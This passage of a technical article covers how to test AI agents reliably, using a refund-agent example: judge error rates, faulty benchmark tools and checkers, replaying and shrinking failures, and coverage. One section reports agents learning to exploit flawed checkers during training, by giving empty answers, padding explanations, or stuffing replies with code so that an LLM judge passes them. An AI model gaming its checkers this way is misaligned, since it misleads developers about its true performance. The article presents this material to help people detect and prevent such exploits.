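Suppose the new refund agent writes longer replies, which raise the judge's false alarm rate from 1% to 2%. Both the old and new agents fail once in 1,000 runs. With the judge's old error rates, the formula estimates a failure rate of about 1.2% for the new agent, making it look nearly 12 times worse than the old one.

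Fiedler had better results with PPI++, which starts from the failure rate in human-labelled runs and uses the judge's verdicts to make the estimate more precise. It needs new human labels for each agent, so it loses much of the labelling work that a judge would save. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also combines a few human labels with many verdicts from a judge. One version lets the judge's error rates differ between groups of inputs, which would suit a judge that is more accurate on late parcels than on bereavements.

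### Getting more from an imperfect judge

A simple improvement is to give the judge fewer runs. *Willful Disobedience* recommends separating rules that code can check from those that need judgement. In the refund shop, code can select the runs in which the agent departed from the ordinary rules or a customer asked it to. If 2,000 of the 100,000 runs meet this condition and include all 100 failures, the same judge will still catch 95 of them but raise only 19 false alarms, so 83% of its flags will be correct. The selection has to be broad enough to include the failures, because the judge can't catch any in runs it isn't given.

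With several judges, a case can be marked "undecided" when they disagree. Liu and colleagues accepted a verdict only when three strong judges agreed, and sent the remaining 10.3% of cases to people. Kappa was 0.79 on the decided cases, compared with 0.73 when the majority decided every case, but most of the gain came from leaving out the hard cases. If the judges disagreed on 10% of the shop's 100,000 runs, people would have to read 10,000 traces, about nine times as many as the single judge flagged.

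Adding a weak judge makes the results worse. When GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-5.4-mini disagreed in the same study, the stronger model was right 142 times and the weaker one 12 times. Requiring both to report a failure lowered kappa from 0.63 to 0.57. Before adding a judge, Liu and colleagues suggest checking how often each judge is right when the two disagree. If one is right far more often, the other contributes mainly noise.

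Running one judge several times helps only with random errors. If its errors were independent, reporting a failure only when all three runs return "fail" would cut the false alarm rate from 1% to one in a million, but it would also lower the share of failures caught from 95% to 86%. However, a judge that applies the wrong refund period in one run will probably do so in all three.

Rohlfs and colleagues repeated the judging, chose the best model for each task, and softened the rubrics, often so that a debatable case passed. Flags on the 2,482 artificial cases fell from 4,002 to 88, while correct flags rose from 24 to 43. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. Passing debatable cases suits a team that wants only clear faults, but it would hide specification gaps in the refund policy. The shop would do better to mark debatable cases "undecided" and send a sample to the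 managers.

Human review of the flagged runs removes false alarms, but at five minutes each, the 1,094 flags in the first example would take about 91 hours. Reviewing only the flagged runs also can't reveal the five failures that the judge missed. If the tester also reviews 1,000 unflagged runs chosen at random, the chance of including at least one of the five is only about 5%. If the tester finds no failures in that sample, they still can't rule out almost 300 missed failures among all the unflagged runs.

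Random checks are more useful for keeping an estimate valid. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines judges' verdicts with randomly chosen human checks. Its estimates remained valid when the judges were biased, when their errors were strongly correlated, and when all of them failed on the same 8% of cases. Worse judges only increased the number of human labels needed for a given precision. That number may still be large for failures as rare as one in 1,000.

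Planting failures takes less work and can also reveal a judge's blind spots. The tester adds an unjustified exception to a trace that passed and checks whether the judge flags it. Rohlfs and colleagues built 570 severe failures, between 12 and 79 for each judge, and the revised judges detected all of them. But with only 12 cases, a perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%. The failures were also unambiguous by design, so the result doesn't show how often the judges would miss a subtler one, such as an agent helping a customer think of a good reason.

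## Faults in the test environment and in the checker

A checker written in ordinary code, unlike a judge, always gives the same verdict on the same run, but that verdict can be wrong. If the shop's simulated payment tool reports a refund without recording it, a final-state checker fails an agent that did everything right. If the tool skips a test it should make, an agent that broke the policy may pass. A checker that reads the wrong field will give wrong verdicts even when every tool works. Repeating the run won't reveal any of these faults.

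### Checking a tool against its own description

*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tests whether the simulated tools in four published benchmarks match their descriptions. It treats each description as a contract that a program can check. One example is `refuel_data`, a tool in τ²-bench's telephone company that adds mobile data to a customer's line and bills for it.

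1. **Write the contract.** According to the tool's documentation, the line must be active. A person or a language model turns this into a condition that a program can evaluate, and records the exact words behind it. A contract also lists the changes that the tool should make, what it should leave alone, and which inputs should affect the result.
2. **Probe the tool.** A program searches the benchmark's starting data for values that meet the condition and values that break it. Here it found a customer with a suspended line and requested 40 GB for that line.
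3. **Compare the state before and after.** The tool should have returned an error and changed nothing. Instead, the line gained 40 GB, the customer got a bill for $80, and the tool reported success. The source code showed why. Somebody had "commented out" the test of the line's status, which means marking those lines of code as a comment so that the computer skips them.
4. **Trace the scores.** Another program works out which fields the fault can affect, which parts of the scoring code read those fields, and which tasks use that code. For this fault, the answer was 1,135 of 2,285 telephone tasks.

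The last figure counts tasks whose score depends on a field the fault could affect, not wrong scores. No reference solution in τ²-bench triggers this fault or the other one the researchers confirmed there, in which an airline tool cancels a booking without releasing the seats.

To find out whether the missing test could change a score, Bellibatlu and colleagues altered the 1,120 reference solutions that add data so that each one suspended the line just before the purchase and reactivated it right after. τ²-bench gave all 1,120 altered runs full marks. When the researchers restored the missing test, the purchase failed and so did all of the runs. Every run makes the same purchase, so this is closer to one result than to 1,120. It also doesn't show how often a real agent would add data to a suspended line.

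A fault like this matters more in randomized testing than in a fixed set of tasks. A generator that varies the line's status will soon produce a customer who wants data on a suspended line, and the agent will get no error.

### Six classes of defect

Bellibatlu and colleagues define six classes of defect. They found the first four in published benchmarks. The last two examples in the table are hypothetical.

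| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom effect | The tool reports success but doesn't make the change | A clinical tool confirms an entry that it never makes |
| Unenforced precondition | The tool acts although a stated condition is false | A suspended line gets more data |
| Ignored argument | An input that should matter has no effect | A car rental loses its end time |
| Partial effect | The tool makes only some of the stated changes | A cancelled booking keeps its seats |
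| Invariant break | Valid calls lead to a state that should be impossible | Two partial refunds add up to more than the payment |
| Reset leak | A reset doesn't restore the starting state | The last run's refund is still in the database |

Every simulation simplifies, and the researchers treat a simplification as a defect unless the interface discloses it to the agent. A comment in the source code doesn't count as disclosure, because the agent never sees it. The maintainers can fix an undisclosed simplification by changing either the code or the description the agent sees. Changing the description is quicker, but a note such as "this tool doesn't really pay anyone" also tells the agent that it is in a test, which may change its behaviour. For the refund agent, it would be better to fix the code.

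The clearest case is MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated health records. According to the paper, the test environment never carries out requests to change a record, but the agent gets a message that its request was "accepted and executed successfully". The scoring code uses the same message as evidence. None of the 150 tasks that call for a change has a checker that reads the record afterwards. The published success rates on these tasks, which range from 0% to 71.33% across 12 models, are still a useful measure of how often a model sent the right request. An agent that reopened the record to check its work would find the entry missing and might submit it again.

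The main audit covered 34 tools and confirmed seven defects in them. It also confirmed that MedAgentBench scores a change from the message that reports it. The researchers informed three of the four development teams on 12 September 2026 (the fourth doesn't accept outside reports). The telephone tool was still faulty that day.

An audit of the tasks alone can miss such faults. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) covered 168 benchmarks. It found five minor problems and no major ones in 114 of τ²-bench's telephone tasks. The tasks may well be sound, since the fault is in a tool they use.

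Faults can also lie in the software that connects the model to its tools. *LogicHunter* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) found 40 previously unknown bugs in three popular frameworks for building agents, and the frameworks' developers had confirmed 30 of them. If the shop uses the same framework for its customers, a failure caused by such a bug is real, but changing the model won't fix it.

### How much the audit misses

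Bellibatlu and colleagues also tested their method by planting 51 faults in the benchmarks' tools. The method detected 11, missed 33, and gave no usable verdict on the other seven. In 29 of the 33 misses, the contract covered the fault but no probe exposed it. Better probes would therefore probably help more than longer contracts, although some of the planted changes may have had no effect to detect.

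The method raised few false alarms. All 25 of its flags on planted faults were correct, but it also flagged two of five harmless cases chosen to resemble defects. In one of these two false alarms, the program set the number of bags on a booking to the number already there. The booking stayed the same, so the program reported that the tool had ignored the input.

Seven of the eight main findings came from people reading the source code, and the eighth came from a simple scan of the code. Running the tools confirmed six of the eight. The method found one fault on its own, among 12 further tools from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. A calendar tool's description says that a cancelled event no longer appears in the calendar, but it still does. The researchers had then examined all 25 AgentDojo tools that change something, and at least five didn't match their descriptions. A clean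 result for the other tools is only weak evidence that they work, because the method missed so many planted faults.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for finding faults in tasks and checkers. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. *Outcome validity* means that the checker passes a run if and only if the agent completed the task. A third part of the checklist covers how developers report results and known weaknesses. Of the ten benchmarks assessed in the paper, seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and none met every reporting criterion.

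The best-known example comes from the original τ-bench by Yao and colleagues, which has 50 airline tasks. In 38% of them, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct final state is an unchanged database, so an agent that returns only empty responses passes all of them. That agent scored higher than one based on GPT-4o, which solved 35% of the tasks. A few other tasks require only that certain text appear in the agent's reply, so an agent can pass them by reciting the whole database.

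Faults can also lower scores. OSWorld tests agents that operate a computer, and some of its tasks use live websites. Changes to those sites broke 13 of its 46 Chrome browser tasks, which lowered one agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 percentage points.

Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in web applications. One type of attack makes a database pause. The benchmark counted this attack as successful if the pause command appeared in the database's log, even if the database never ran it. This raised the measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points. The researchers noticed another fault because agents kept passing the check for the same attack in trial runs. The agents could reach a supposedly protected server directly through a shared network, and closing that route lowered the success rate by 10 points.

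Other benchmarks have since been repaired too. τ³-bench, the March 2026 version of the benchmark by Yao and colleagues, corrects expected actions, resolves ambiguities and tightens the checks in the airline, retail and telephone tasks. Many of the corrections came from an audit by Amazon. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes how AI agents looked for faults in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and proposed repairs. The maintainers reviewed the proposals and released the accepted ones as version 2.1.

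In November 2026, Zhang, Bai and colleagues reported in *Veritas* that an agent could still get full marks on 23 airline tasks by doing nothing. The set they tested included the banking tasks introduced with τ³-bench. A checker could at least require the agent to look up the booking.

### Testing a checker with known runs

The most direct way to test a checker is to give it runs for which the tester already knows the correct verdict. Zhang and colleagues derive most of these from a task's reference solution. For Ana's $60 refund, the set might be:

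| Test run | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Verify Ana's identity, look up the order, refund $60 | Pass |
| Do nothing | Fail |
| Skip the identity check, then refund $60 | Fail |
| Refund $59 | Fail |
| Refund $60 twice | Fail |
| Look up the order twice, then follow the reference solution | Pass |

The near misses, in which an agent skips a step or gets one value slightly wrong, are the most informative test runs. Zhang and colleagues tested 146 airline and banking tasks this way. On 89 of them, the checker gave every test run the right verdict. On another 33, it failed the agent that did nothing, but it caught only 53% of near misses on average. The other 24 were airline tasks in which the reference solution changes nothing in the database, including the 23 on which an agent got full marks for doing nothing.

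Agents that act at random provide a baseline. With the small refund generator from earlier, an agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to pay the requested amount would pass the final-state check half the time. An agent that never pays would pass 83% of the time, so even a score of 85% would be unimpressive.

The tester can also plant faults in the checker. If deleting the rule against double refunds doesn't change the verdict on any test run, none of the test runs exercises that rule. *VerifierBench* (2026) altered checkers in 1,410 ways across 222 tasks, and the test runs exposed every alteration. The developers kept only tasks that met this standard, so the result shows that the standard can be met, but not how often ordinary test runs would meet it.

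Replaying a reference solution shows that the task is possible and that the checker can pass a correct run, but it can't reveal an error that the reference solution shares. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces several such errors in benchmarks based on written policies. The airline tool that doesn't release seats is another example. τ²-bench computes the expected final database by running the reference solution through its own tools. The seats are then missing from both the expected database and the agent's, so the two match and the agent passes. To catch such errors, somebody has to work out at least some of the expected results without using the simulated tools.

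### Measuring both kinds of error

A checker that fails every run never misses a failure, so the tester has to count false alarms too. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tested a deliberately weak checker of tool calls on 500 incorrect calls. When the checker looked only for the required fields, it accepted 437 of them. Ray then added one rule at a time:

| Rule added | Incorrect calls still accepted |
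|---|---|
| The tool's name must be right | 374 |
| The values must be right | 187 |
| No unexpected fields | 124 |
| No duplicate fields | 62 |
| Nothing before or after the call | 0 |

The test contained no correct calls, so the final zero doesn't show whether the strict checker would reject those as well. In another of Ray's tests, the widely used program `jsonschema` rejected all 80 incorrect calls, but it couldn't read any of them in the format supplied, so the result is no evidence that it can recognize a wrong value.

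*DocOps* (2026), a benchmark for editing documents, reports that people disagreed with six of the 128 checker verdicts they reviewed. Three were wrong passes and three were wrong failures. The checkers caught 174 of 180 planted faults.

Counting false alarms is especially important if a language model writes the checker. In Veritas, a system by Zhang and colleagues, a coding agent writes a checker from the task's description without seeing a solution. On Terminal-Bench, these checkers rejected 97% of runs in which the agent did nothing, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Testing them only on planted failures would therefore have made them look much better than they were. When the benchmarks' own checkers made errors, they usually accepted wrong runs instead.

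Planted faults also cover only errors that somebody thought of. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks on a simulated phone, tested its checker on altered reference solutions and then compared the checker's verdicts with human labels on 450 real runs. The checker, which combines code with a language model, matched the human labels 98% of the time. According to *ARE* (2025), which describes the software behind the benchmark, the same language model used alone as a judge matched them only 72% of the time, and 53% of the runs it passed were real successes.

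### How training exploits a faulty checker

An agent can learn to exploit a faulty checker without knowing that the checker exists. Suppose a developer trains the refund agent in rounds, each time making it imitate the runs that passed. Handling requests properly passes 60% of the time. In one run out of 1,000, the agent happens to write a strange message that confuses the checker and always passes. If each behaviour's share of the next round is proportional to how often it passed, the share $p_n$ of strange messages after $n$ rounds satisfies

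$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=\frac{0.001}{0.999}\left(\frac{1}{0.6}\right)^n.$$

After 14 rounds, more than half of the runs use the trick. Real training methods are more complicated, but they also make rewarded behaviour more common.

In this model, an error becomes more common only if it passes more often than good behaviour does. Abrich points out that AppWorld's faulty tests give a run with a duplicate payment request the same reward as a correct run. Training on those tests would neither encourage nor eliminate duplicates.

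To exploit a consistent error in the checker, an agent also has to come across it at least once. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect checkers in training, concludes that exploitation depends largely on whether this happens. It describes an experiment on mathematics problems in which five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers that the judge accepted.

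*Gaia2* describes an agent that learned to exploit the checker during training. On questions that required a search, the agent began to fill its replies with increasingly complex code. The replies contained no useful information, but they overwhelmed the language model in the checker, which passed them. Adding a check on the style of the reply solved the problem.

A checker that is accurate before training can become unreliable during it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a small checker model that did well on a fixed set of answers. During training, the quality of the trained model's answers eventually fell steeply, as measured by a separate, stronger model. Training had changed the kinds of answers the checker received, so its accuracy on the fixed set was no longer a good guide to its reliability.

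*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage from faulty checkers on a task where the true score could be calculated exactly. A small language model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. A good explanation names the facts that determined the decision and no others. One faulty checker rewarded explanations that included enough facts to settle the decision, but didn't penalize them for including irrelevant facts.

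After 150 training steps, the faulty checker gave the model an average score of 0.94, while the model's true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. The model had learned to pad its explanations, in one case by citing eight facts when only three mattered. Training with the exact checker instead raised the true score to 0.87. Training with the faulty checker did worse than training with the exact one in all ten repetitions, although the size of the difference varied, and in three repetitions it could have been due to chance. The problem had already shown up in a test before training, when the faulty checker ranked the worse of two explanations higher about 21% of the time.

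Even without training, a developer who keeps rewriting the refund agent's instructions until its pass rate rises, or who picks the best of 50 versions by pass rate, favours versions that benefit from the checker's mistakes. One safeguard is to have people, or a separate and stricter checker, score a random sample of runs, and never use those scores to improve the agent. If the pass rate rises but these scores don't, the developer should examine the checker before trusting the improvement.

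## Turning a failing run into a repeatable test

Suppose the refund agent refunds an order twice, and people confirm that neither the simulated shop nor the checker was at fault. The tester then knows only that the agent can fail. Someone has to reproduce the failure to fix it and to check later whether the fix worked.

### What to record

The random seed alone isn't enough, because it reproduces the scenario only until somebody edits the generator. If a programmer adds a field for gift cards, seed 4127 may produce a different order. Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing, has a similar problem. It can print a compact code for each failing input, but the code may stop working in the next version, so Hypothesis' *Replaying failed tests* recommends writing the input itself into the test. For the refund agent, the record should contain:

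- the whole scenario as data, with the seed and the version of the generator
- the shop's database before the run, and the date that the tools report
- every tool call and its result, including errors and timeouts
- every message from the simulated customer, with that model's version and instructions
- the agent's instructions and tool descriptions, and the code that connects them
- the exact version of the agent's model, its sampling settings such as temperature, and every reply it gave

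A hosted model may still act differently when the run is repeated. The provider may have updated it, and even an unchanged model can vary at temperature zero. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) adds that some frontier models don't accept a temperature setting. A local model did replay exactly when it used a fixed seed and handled one request at a time. For hosted models, the paper recommends recording each reply and reporting how often the replayed actions match the recorded ones.

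The tester also has to decide what counts as the same run. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) replayed failed runs from AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday apps, using two methods. One method matched the recorded text exactly in far more replays than the other, but most of the gap disappeared when the study compared database changes and the checker's verdict. For a double refund, the database is the better standard, because the agent can word its apology differently and still issue the refund twice.

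### How many reruns

If a failure has a 5% chance per run, the chance of seeing it at least once in 20 reruns is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

If a failure recurs in 5% of reruns, a tester who gives up after 20 clean reruns would dismiss it about a third of the time. A 95% chance of seeing the failure again takes 59 reruns, which cost $11.80 at 20 cents per conversation.

### Shrinking a failing input

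A failing scenario usually contains far more than is needed to reproduce the failure. *Evaluating Shrinking (Experience Report)* (Keles, Miao and Lampropoulos, 2026) shows a randomly generated 31-node tree that exposed a bug, although only one node mattered. *Shrinking* is an automatic search for a smaller input that still fails.

Turning a failing run into a repeatable test can save a lot of work. The lecture slides *Property-based testing, race conditions, and QuickCheck* describe a database at the payments company Klarna that had produced errors every other month for a year. Engineers had spent more than six weeks on the problem and suspected that files larger than a gigabyte were the cause. The shrunken test needed only one record and five calls to reproduce the problem, and the fix took less than a day.

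In QuickCheck, the programmer can supply a function that lists smaller variants of an input. QuickCheck tries them in order, moves to the first one that still fails, and repeats until none of the variants fails. The result is a local minimum, so a smaller failing input may still exist.

The shrinking function doesn't enforce the generator's constraints. In a refund scenario, it might halve the payment but leave an earlier refund unchanged, making the refund larger than the payment. *Programmable Property-Based Testing* (2026) describes the same problem with generated C programs, where shrinking can introduce behaviour that the language doesn't define.

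Hypothesis simplifies a failing input by shrinking the random choices behind it and running the generator again. *Test-Case Reduction via Test-Case Generation* (MacIver and Donaldson, 2020) demonstrates this on a program that crashes when given a lopsided tree. In the paper's generator, a 1 bit makes a branch and a 0 bit makes a leaf. The first failing tree took 25 bits. Hypothesis cut the sequence to 15 bits and then to seven, `1011000`. It then swapped two bits to get `1010100`, because it ranks sequences of the same length by value, smallest first. The shrinker needs no tree-specific code, and the generator could have produced every result itself. If a refund generator never makes a refund larger than the payment, the shrunken scenario won't contain one either.

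To shrink a failing scenario, the tool has to record the individual choices made in generating it. Shrinking the seed would not work, because seeds 4126 and 4127 give unrelated scenarios.

Keles and colleagues found that QuickCheck's method was usually faster than two tools that build shrinking into the generator, with competitive final results. That speed matters little for the refund agent, because the conversations take nearly all the time and money. Keeping the scenarios valid is more important, which favours shrinking the choices.

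### Why shrinking misleads with agents

Both methods assume that an input always fails or always passes. According to Hypothesis' *Flaky failures*, the library raises an error if a failure doesn't recur when it replays the input. An agent can pass and fail on the same scenario, which can mislead the shrinker in two ways. The shrinker may keep an irrelevant detail because a smaller scenario that still triggers the fault happened to pass. It may also accept a smaller scenario that hardly ever triggers the fault because it happened to fail once, and it never goes back. If the shrinker runs 20 variants once each, and each has a 10% chance of failing, it has an 88% chance of seeing at least one failure.

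Groce and Holmes, in *Practical Automatic Lightweight Nondeterminism and Flaky Test Detection and Debugging for Python*, compare this to publication bias in science, where lucky positive results get published and negative ones don't. In one example, ordinary shrinking reduced a 500-step test that almost always showed unpredictable behaviour to two steps that showed it only about 20% of the time.

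They then tried to keep the rate above 50%. Running each variant 100 times and requiring 50 hits still gave a rate well below that, because the shrinker tries so many variants that some reach 50 hits by chance. Requiring at least five hits in each of ten separate batches of ten runs gave a test with a rate near 60%. It also took fewer runs, since the program can drop a bad variant after the first batch with fewer than five hits.

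A tester can apply a smaller version of this rule to the refund agent. Suppose the customer in the failing scenario is impatient, has moved house, paid with two cards, complains about the courier and has already had a full refund. The agent refunds her again in 16 of 20 runs. The tester tries one simplification at a time, runs two batches of ten, and keeps the change only if both batches contain at least five double refunds.

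| Change | Double refunds, first ten runs | Double refunds, second ten runs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore her old address | 8 | 7 | Keep |
| Make her patient | 5 | 2 | Undo |
| Use one card | 1 | Not needed | Undo |
| Drop the complaint about the courier | 9 | 8 | Keep |

These 70 runs cost $14. A variant that truly fails in 30% of runs would get through a single-run check 30% of the time, but through both batches only about 2% of the time. A variant that still fails in 80% of runs would get through both batches about 99% of the time.

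The rejected changes suggest that the second card matters most. In seven of 20 runs with a patient customer, the agent still paid the customer twice, so the failure doesn't require impatience, though impatience probably makes it more common.

*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) uses a lighter check when shortening the worked examples in a prompt. It labels each cut "preserved", "lost" or "unresolved", and a cut counts as preserved only if the model gives the same matching outputs in two runs. The second run takes little compute, but a shortened prompt with a 30% chance of success would still pass both runs 9% of the time.

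Shrinking a test can also make its failure more common. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) shrank failing tests of an elevator system, a wheeled robot and a robot arm controlled by a learned model. The shorter tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. This can happen if the removed part sometimes prevented the failure. For example, a customer asking for a refund might mention last week's payment in passing, which reminds the agent of it.

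Valle and colleagues used repeated runs and a statistical comparison to decide whether a shortened test still caused the original failure. Doing this after every cut took too many runs, so their faster methods make several provisional cuts before checking, and return to an earlier version if the failure has disappeared.

### Grouping failures and finding the cause

A steered search may return hundreds of failing runs with only a few causes. The tester can first do a quick sort by the property the agent broke and the order of its tool calls, then shrink a few runs from each group. Trail of Bits' *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About Test-Case Reduction* (2019) points out that it is often impossible to tell whether a failure is a duplicate, or even a bug, before simplifying it. The simplified run may show that the specification or the test generator is at fault.

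The shrinker should also check that the same property still fails. If it removes the customer's correct identity details, the agent may start paying an impostor, so the run still fails but for a different reason. *SEDCoT* (2026), which uses a language model to translate old COBOL programs, describes this risk for any shrinker that only distinguishes "fail" from "pass".

In the refund example, which involves two cards, the agent may issue double refunds because the lookup tool lists refunds separately for each card and the agent reads only the first entry. To check this, the tester can restore the run to the point just after the lookup, then continue it 20 times with the original result and 20 times with one that also gives the total refunded. If double refunds drop from 16 to 2, the layout of the lookup result is probably a large part of the problem. *Causal Agent Replay* uses the same principle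 of changing one step and comparing what follows. The comparison works only if the replay restores the exact state before that step.

### Recorded traces and mocked replies

After the shop changes the lookup tool, it needs a test that will show whether the fault returns. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams at BMW and Amazon Web Services build such tests. They record a trace for each turn of the conversation, with an entry for every model call and tool call. A test then checks details in the trace, such as which tool the agent called and with what arguments.

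To get a conversation into the right state, they often use a *mock*, a stand-in that returns scripted replies instead of calling the model. In one of their tests, for a drivers' assistant, the mock greets the driver and calls the tools that check the car. The real model then takes over, and the driver asks for winter tyres on Monday. The test passes if the agent looks up the available appointments and books the right one.

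Kohl and colleagues suggest the same method for customer complaints. The developer uses the recorded conversation to write a failing test, changes the agent until the test passes, and keeps the test. Kohl and colleagues report that their developers found causes faster this way, but they rely on the developers' impressions and give no measurements.

Mocked replies are free, instant and identical every time. But they remove the model's decisions from the test. If the script contains the second refund call, the test can show whether the payment tool rejects it, but not whether the agent would still make it. The tester therefore has to choose which parts to run live:

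| Live part | Replayed part | What the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Checker only | The whole run | Whether a repaired checker flags the double refund |
| Payment tool | All the model's replies | Whether the tool blocks a second refund |
| Model, after the lookup | Everything up to the lookup | Whether the agent decides to pay again |
| Agent, customer and tools | Only the starting scenario | Whether the failure still occurs in a full conversation |

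*Chronicle* (2026) automates this choice. The developer picks which model or tool calls run new code, and the program returns recorded results for the others. It also counts the calls to each replayed part, so a changed agent can't make extra calls unnoticed.

The tool's own evaluation used six recorded failures. With every part replayed, each run gave the same result in all 20 repetitions, as it should when no model is involved. With some parts live, the tests flagged every unfixed failure and accepted both the fixes and harmless edits. They also caught deliberately broken versions of the fixes, which fully replayed tests could not catch.

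### AgentAssay

A test with a live model needs several runs. If the agent used to fail the scenario 80% of the time, three clean runs after a fix are good evidence, because the old agent would produce them less than 1% of the time. If the agent used to fail 5% of the time, equally strong evidence would take about 94 clean runs.

*AgentAssay*, published in March 2026, turns such results into a verdict. The tester sets a minimum pass rate, and the program calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the agent's true pass rate. The verdict is "pass" if the whole range is at or above the minimum, "fail" if the whole range is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Suppose the minimum is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its runs. The range starts at about 79% after 50 runs, 83% after 100 and just over 85% after 200, so only the 200-run result is a pass.

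When comparing a new version with an old one, the program reports a failure only if the pass rate drops by more than chance would plausibly explain and by enough to matter. By the paper's formula, a 90% chance of detecting a drop in pass rate from 90% to 80% requires about 215 runs of each version, which cost $43 per version for a single refund scenario.

*AgentAssay* saves runs with a *sequential test*, which updates a score after every run and stops once the evidence is strong enough. To distinguish a pass rate of 90% from one of 80%, the score changes by

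$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.9}\approx-0.12 \text{ after a pass},\qquad \ln\frac{0.2}{0.1}\approx 0.69 \text{ after a failure.}$$

With a 5% risk of failing a good agent and a 10% risk of passing a bad one, the test passes the agent if the log-likelihood ratio falls to −2.25 and fails it if the ratio rises to 2.89. An agent that never fails a run passes the test after 20 runs, but each failed run cancels out about six successful runs.

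In the paper's experiments, the sequential test needed 22 runs where a fixed plan used 100, which cut the cost in tokens by about 78%. The agents passed every run, however, so the test always stopped at the same point. Savings would be smaller for an agent that sometimes fails. By the paper's formula, the test above takes about 54 runs on average, whether the true rate is 90% or 80%. (The paper's own example gives 52 and 34, but the formula doesn't produce the second figure.)

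The paper also reports savings of 100% from analysing stored traces instead of running the agent. Stored traces are enough for applying a new checker to old runs, but they can't show whether a new version of the agent has become worse. The paper says that comparing versions requires fresh runs of the new one.

Another feature summarizes each trace in 14 numbers, such as its length, cost and use of tools, and looks for shifts in them between versions. The paper reports that this detected changes 86% of the time, while comparing pass rates detected none. But no agent's pass rate had changed, and experiments with deliberately worsened agents were still in preparation. Such an alert is a good reason to read some traces, but it doesn't show that the agent has become worse.

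### Testing fresh variants

A fix can make one scenario pass without correcting the general fault. An instruction such as "check both cards when a customer says her refund never arrived" might fix the saved conversation but not help a customer who says she was charged twice. Training the agent on the saved scenario carries the same risk, because the agent may learn the scenario's details instead of the rule.

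A shrunken failing input can lead a language model to an overly specific fix when it repairs the code. *SEDCoT* therefore gives the model the full failing input in the first rounds and the shrunken one only in the last.

The remedy is to test new scenarios from the same part of the scenario space. *Hypothesis-awkward* (2026) notes that nobody can fit a program to samples that don't exist until the test runs. For the double refund, the generator can keep the two cards and the earlier refund but draw new names, amounts, dates and complaints each time. If the agent still fails 10% of these runs, 30 variants have a 96% chance of exposing at least one failure.

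Some variants should have a different correct outcome. If the shop has refunded only $20 of a $60 payment, it may still owe the customer $40. An agent that has learned to refuse everyone with an earlier refund would pass the original regression test but fail this variant.

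## What the generated scenarios cover

Thirty new variants of one double refund leave most of the refund agent's work untested. Coverage is the percentage of a space that the runs have exercised, and it depends heavily on how someone defines that space beforehand. Suppose the agent looks up an order, verifies the customer and pays her in a single run. That run scores 100% if the space is the agent's three tools, but only 0.25% if the space is every possible delivery day in the last 400.

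Testers of agents can declare at least four kinds of space:

| Space | Refund example | What a score of 100% can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Every branch that handles the model's replies | A branch that ran and did the wrong thing, but no test checked the result |
| Tools and workflow paths | Every tool, and every permitted order of calls | A payment of the wrong amount |
| Features of the situation | Every pairing of customer mood and order status | A feature that nobody listed, such as a partial refund |
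| Observed behaviours | Every sequence of tool calls that the runs can produce | Behaviours that need a situation the generator can't create |

### Code that handles the model's replies

An agent combines a language model with ordinary code, often called the *harness*. The harness sends messages to the model, processes its replies, carries out its tool calls and stores the history. One branch of this code might handle a refund call that is missing the amount.

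*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined ten popular open-source agents and measured how much of their model-dependent code the developers' own tests run. Code counted as model-dependent if it relied, directly or through other code, on something the model returned. This code made up 22% of the lines on average but contained 32% of the branches. The existing tests ran 44% of its lines and 41% of its branches. Line coverage ranged from 5% in RD-Agent to 93% in Kimi Code, whose developers had built reusable tools for faking valid model replies.

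The researchers also read 700 of the conditions that decide which branch the code takes. The tests had tried every outcome for 26% of them, some outcomes for 25%, and none for 50%. Policy checks were tested most thoroughly, with every outcome tried for 15 of 30, probably because a test can make such a check return "allowed" or "forbidden". Conditions that direct the agent's overall workflow were tested least thoroughly, at 14 of 98, followed by error recovery, at 9 of 51. Both depend on what has already happened in the run, which is harder to fake. In the refund agent, tests would likely miss the code that handles a lost payment confirmation.

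When Xiong and colleagues planted small faults in the code that depends on the model, the tests caught 34% of them. Another 38% were in code that no test ran, and 26% were in code that the tests ran without detecting the fault. The tests therefore missed more than 40% of the faults in the code they ran.

Tests of this kind mostly replace the model with scripted replies, so these figures don't show how much code a generator of whole scenarios would reach. A tester can measure that by running a coverage tool with the generated scenarios. If thousands of refund conversations never reach a branch of the code, either the generator can't produce the situation or the model never generates the reply that leads there. The tester can then use a scripted reply to test the branch directly.

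### Tools and workflow paths

Tool coverage is the share of the agent's tools that it called during the runs. *AgentAssay* points out that this ignores how the agent used them, so one trivial call counts as much as a hundred varied ones. It adds separate measures for sequences of actions, states, extreme argument values and the language models that the agent is meant to work with. The measure for states is $1 - e^{-m/\lambda}$, where $m$ is the number of distinct states seen and $\lambda$ is the number expected, so runs that reach exactly the expected number score 63% rather than 100%.

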